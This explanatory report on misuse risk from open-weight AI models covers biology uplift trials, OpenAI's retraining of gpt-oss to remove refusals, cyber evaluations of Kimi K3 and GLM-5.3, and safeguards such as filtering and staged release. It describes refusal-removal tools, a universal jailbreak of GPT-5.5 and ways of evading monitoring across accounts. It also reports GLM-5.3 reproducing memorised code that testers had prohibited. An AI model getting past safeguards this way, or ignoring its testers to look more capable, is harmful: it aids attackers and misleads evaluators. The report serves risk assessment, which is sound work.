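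Developers have run some newer trials with people, and Anthropic has published several in its system cards, the reports it releases alongside its models. Zhang and colleagues note that in the 2025 trials, models helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Such trials had only about 8 to 10 participants.

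Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with biologists who had doctorates. Their plans for a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. No plan was fully workable. The effect was much clearer than OpenAI found among biologists in 2024, but the two trials used different tasks and scoring, so comparing the results doesn't show how fast models have improved. Like the 2024 studies, this trial tested planning, not execution.

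No repeat of the eight-week trial with 2026 models appears to have been published yet. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. The forecasters had overestimated the first result and may now have overcorrected. They would raise their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of people with models completed the tasks in a repeat, compared with 5% of people without them.

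Trials of this kind are slow. A team of four worked on this one for more than a year, according to an account by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a good set of test questions, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author proposes running such a trial about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release.

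The benefit has probably grown, but nobody has measured by how much, so the laboratory result offers little reassurance about current models.

### What the trials imply for an open model

Neither of the two main studies tested an open model. But an open model as capable as those in the trials should help a novice about as much, and it would have no safeguards once the user removed its refusals.

The laboratory trial is the closer comparison because its models had no classifiers. They still had any refusals they were trained to make, so an open model of the same ability with its refusals removed might be slightly more helpful. The open models of late 2026 are probably also more capable. If they are only a few months behind closed models in biology, as they are overall, the best of them are already more capable than the models in both studies.

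The trials don't show how much help safeguards would have prevented. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards barely hindered their participants, because 89.6% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure is rough because it comes from an AI system that looked for complaints in participants' written comments, and the same system found mentions of model refusals among 22% of the control group, who had no model. The questions also came from scientific tests, so participants had no need to mention a harmful purpose.

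Safeguards have also changed a great deal since then. Under Fable 5's original biology classifiers, a novice would have received far less help than the 2025 participants did, so the difference between a well-guarded closed model and an open one may now be much larger than either study suggests.

Researchers could measure this difference with a third group. One group would have only the internet, another would have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would have the same model with them off. The difference in results between the last two groups would show the value of the safeguards. METR's author says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are there, because most of the costs are fixed. But an extra group needs more participants, and if success is as rare as it was in 2025, each group would need several hundred.

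Timing is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. METR points out that relying on occasional trials makes sense only if a developer can reverse its decision. The developer of an open model can't, so it needs the trial results before it releases the model. But it usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Open models lag behind closed ones, so researchers could test the best closed model with its safeguards off as soon as it exists and treat the result as a forecast for open models a few months later. An eight-week trial would fit into a four-month lag if a trained team and a laboratory were ready beforehand. The forecast would fail if an open model caught up sooner or was unusually good at biology.

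Some open developers ask the narrower question of whether a model adds risk beyond that of other open models. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models in its biology tests and rates Beam's effect "Limited", partly because it doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. This comparison leaves out whatever risk those models have already added beyond internet search.

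The largest gap in the evidence is that no public trial appears to have tested trained biologists in a laboratory with and without a model. Trained biologists are far fewer than novices, but they would need much less help to become dangerous, and OpenAI's 2024 study found tentative signs that they gain more from a model. According to a METR publication, trials with expert teams are essential but much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

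## What an open model adds when other models are already available

The biology trials compare models with the internet alone, but a developer deciding whether to publish an open model has to compare it with the open models already available. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss, and its researchers published the fullest such comparison so far.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

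Developers had usually tested open models by counting how often the version they planned to release refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. So they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

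OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used the company's best training methods and did not release the retrained models.

They compared the results with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the level at which its framework requires special safeguards. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3.

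| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions about creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
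| Four tests run with SecureBio (average) | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone searching code in private might accept that many attempts, but they would probably deter an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

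OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what was already available. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

The study's best-known weakness is that the researchers retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get from DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, so it supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The error matters more for estimating how dangerous open models were overall, which the study may understate.

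Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers didn't try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had left out of the original training. A model roughly equal to o3 was also not far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology, since OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High only weeks earlier.

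Wallace and colleagues also warned of the ratchet problem described earlier, in which a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump.

### Three releases in one summer

Open models have improved a lot since that study, especially at long tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They estimate the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

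UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a multi-step attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test of writing exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on about 20.

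One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model did things that would normally set off an alarm. Still, the agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

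The AI security company Irregular tested the same models on its own set of multistage attacks. At the end of 2025, every model with published results, open or closed, had scored zero. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete one of these attacks. GLM-5.3, which succeeded it as the leading open model in cybersecurity, completed three of 13, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

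| Open model | Weights published | Average step reached in the 32-step attack | Irregular's multistage attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | At least one |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | – | 3 of 13 |

In less than three months, open models went from completing none of Irregular's attacks to completing nearly a quarter of them, though comparing each model only with the one before it would have shown a moderate advance each time. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this pattern.

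Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, which produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that did about as well on this test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, and one benchmark can't show that two models are equally capable. But the result is consistent with Irregular's independent findings.

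Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws may come from remembering its training data. Irregular also gave it open-source programs with deliberately planted flaws. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it remembered from training. It did this even when the testers prohibited it from reproducing such code. Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models, so this may not distort comparisons between models much, but it does make them all look better at discovering flaws than they are.

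There is much less public evidence about open models in biology. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI's and Irregular's tests cover only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other fields.

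### What the open models refuse

SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), however, the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, which suggests that Z.ai had given it some safeguards. Public jailbreaks didn't help much and often made the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten exploit development tasks that CAISI gave it without mentioning a malicious purpose.

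GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend on what users say they intend, which an attacker can leave out. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

These refusals also protect only the original version of the model. The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals counted over 3,500 altered models made with it by May 2026, with 13 million downloads in total. The number of people downloading them is probably much smaller, since one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly. Many users also want an altered model for fiction, medical questions or security work. But with so many altered models available, an attacker doesn't need to know how to make one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev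 and colleagues, 2026) also notes that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

Size remains an obstacle to running the strongest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fill about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, would need about 320 gigabytes. Amateurs can run small altered models at home, but for the large ones they would have to rent powerful machines or find a company that hosts an altered version.

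### What an attack costs

Open models are cheaper to use, which matters to attackers who work on a large scale. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares prices on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.28.

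An attacker with $10,000 could therefore pay for about 800 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or nearly 36,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lower price helps only with tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro can do. On AISI's long simulated attacks, it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in cybersecurity even at release.

AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so these figures also don't include the cost of running a model privately. Z.ai and DeepSeek can log the requests their customers send. Someone who wants to avoid that has to rent or buy hardware, which may cost a small operation more than paying Anthropic.

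In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40. The work took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of human attention. Almost anyone could afford that price, so the useful comparison is with the time a skilled person using older tools would need for a similar job.

### How long the capability lag is

Estimates of the capability lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed model's ability, range from about two to eight months. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. Epoch AI's figure of four months, given earlier, is an average for the best open models since January. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) assesses GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the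 days between each open model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on a general index.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long simulated attacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
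| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is five months behind the frontier on short tasks and more than seven months behind on long ones, so the size of the gap depends on the choice of test. Irregular's account of Kimi K3 suggests this is because open models know enough about security but are less reliable over a long operation with many setbacks. An open model therefore comes closer to matching the frontier for an attacker who needs quick help with a single step than for one who wants it to carry out a whole break-in.

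The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows each day until a better open model is released, then drops.

AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity is closing. It now measures a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But it was cautious about the future, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances. Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3 suggests that an open model matched Mythos Preview on at least one test in under five months.

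A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models with a four-month lead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open models could, and with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, so the real difference may be larger.

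### What a few months of delay are worth

If an open model will offer the same ability in a few months, safeguards on a closed model can only delay misuse of that ability. Whether the delay is worth the trouble depends on how much harm it prevents, which a simple formula can estimate:

harm avoided ≈ *s* × *h* × *L* + *D*

Here *h* is the harm per month that misusers would do with the closed model if it had no safeguards, beyond what existing tools allow. *s* is the share of that harm that safeguards block, *L* is the lag in months, and *D* is the later harm that defenders prevent by using the lag to fix weaknesses.

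Suppose an unguarded model would add $10 million of harm a month. The table shows, in millions of dollars, the first part of the formula for different safeguards and lags.

| Share of harm blocked | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 63 |
| 60% | 24 | 42 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 |

The second part can be just as large. Suppose the open model would cause $10 million of harm a month in the year after its release, or $120 million in total. If defenders fix enough weaknesses before the release to prevent 30% of that, they prevent $36 million of harm, as much as the strictest safeguards prevent over four months.

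Defenders can do this only if they have the stronger model. Suppose strict safeguards block 90% of misuse but hinder defenders, who then prevent only 10% of the later harm, or $12 million. The total saved over a four-month lag is $48 million. Looser safeguards that block 60% of misuse but let defenders prevent 30% of the later harm save $60 million. With these invented numbers, the critics who say that safeguards hinder defenders are right. But a developer could save up to $72 million by keeping the strict version for the public and giving verified defenders full access.

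The formula fits ongoing crime better than a single planned attack. Four months with less fraud benefit the people who would have lost money in that time. But someone planning one attack may wait for the open model. The delay from safeguards then helps only if the planner gives up, the police find them, or somebody strengthens the defenses first.

Safeguards are useful even if open models always catch up, though some people conclude otherwise, because each new closed model is ahead of open ones for a while. Safeguards therefore continually cover the abilities developed in the last few months, which defenders have had the least time to prepare for. If progress stopped, open models would eventually match everything closed ones could do, and safeguards against misuse would lose most of their value.

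The lag also depends on which companies publish weights. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would probably grow from about three months to about six. By the formula, each safeguard would then prevent about twice as much misuse before an open model caught up.

### Jailbreaks and detection

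The lag can also end early if a closed model of similar ability has weak safeguards, like those FAR.AI's testers broke on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the abilities those two models have, much of the protection from stricter developers' safeguards was already gone.

Careful developers' safeguards have failed too. AISI found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic sessions. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

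These results show that skilled testers can get past classifiers, but the developer still has the user's conversation and account details after a jailbreak. It can report the user, as Anthropic did with the accounts it banned over possible biological weapons work. A report to the authorities can stop someone permanently, while a classifier protects only until an open model catches up.

Long projects give a developer more chances to notice suspicious use. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting any one suspicious session, someone who needs 50 sessions has a 92% chance of being detected at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because this calculation assumes that the chance of detection in each session is independent of the others. A person who has found a way to make their requests look harmless will probably be able to do so every time, and can spread the work over several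 accounts or models.

Anthropic's cases don't show what share of dangerous users it catches, because nobody can count the ones it missed. Detection probably works best against people who are careless or don't know about the alternatives, and worst against well-organized groups.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Since a developer can't monitor an open model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights before publication. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.ai summarize recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

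OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. It had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After both had stopped refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving some of the data had no substantial effect, which suggests that developers have to remove nearly all the relevant material.

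Even thorough filtering limits only what the model learns in training. A user can connect it to a search engine or give it documents, and it may then be able to use information that was filtered out. In the gpt-oss study, web browsing was one of the main reasons the retrained model improved at biology. Filtering would still make misuse harder for people who don't know which documents to look for, but it would do less to stop an expert. It would also make the model less useful to honest biologists, who would need another model for some of their work.

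Developers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training it. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have reversed the best of them with very little further training.

In modular training, a newer idea, the developer trains the model so that certain abilities end up in separate parts, and leaves those parts out of the published weights. Verified users could still use the complete model through the developer's servers, which would combine an open release with tiered access. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Anyone who wants to rely on it for a frontier model should first retrain the published part as Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss, to see how easily an attacker could restore the missing abilities.

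Like filtering, modular training probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because hacking skills are hard to separate from ordinary programming.

### Publishing in stages

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, sorts open models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights in full.
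- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, such as releasing the model in stages, giving access to vetted researchers, or offering it through the developer's servers while tests continue.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

The framework sets a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones. A developer should judge an open model by the most harm a well-funded attacker could do with it, and an ability that is tolerable behind a closed model's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish. The amount of testing also depends on how the model compares with the most capable closed models. A model well below their level needs only light checks, while one that exceeds it needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

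This is a sensible way to use marginal risk, because it concentrates effort on the releases that would add the most risk. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to review how risk has built up over successive releases, so that they notice when small increases add up. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai helped write the rules it would use to judge its own models.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Vetted security partners tested it first. Z.ai then offered it through its own servers and published the weights at the end of the month.

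According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Anthropic found that it could weaken the refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities. By August 31, Abliteration was selling a version with fewer refusals.

The two weeks gave some defenders a short head start. In the earlier invented example, defenders needed 30 days to fix a flaw and attackers needed five to exploit it. With a 14-day head start, attackers would still have 11 days to use the flaw, and defenders outside the group of partners would get no head start.

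*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest security models. After the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with nearly state-of-the-art cyber skills. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, without depending on a few closed companies. That is a fair objection to how closed developers choose who gets access, but publishing the weights gives the same tools to everyone those developers would have turned away.

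A delay before publication is most useful if the tests could still lead the developer to keep the weights private. Otherwise it only postpones the risk by two weeks. Under the framework, a developer can keep a yellow-zone model on its own servers indefinitely or let only approved users download it. The second option is fragile because a single approved user could leak the file and make it available to everyone.
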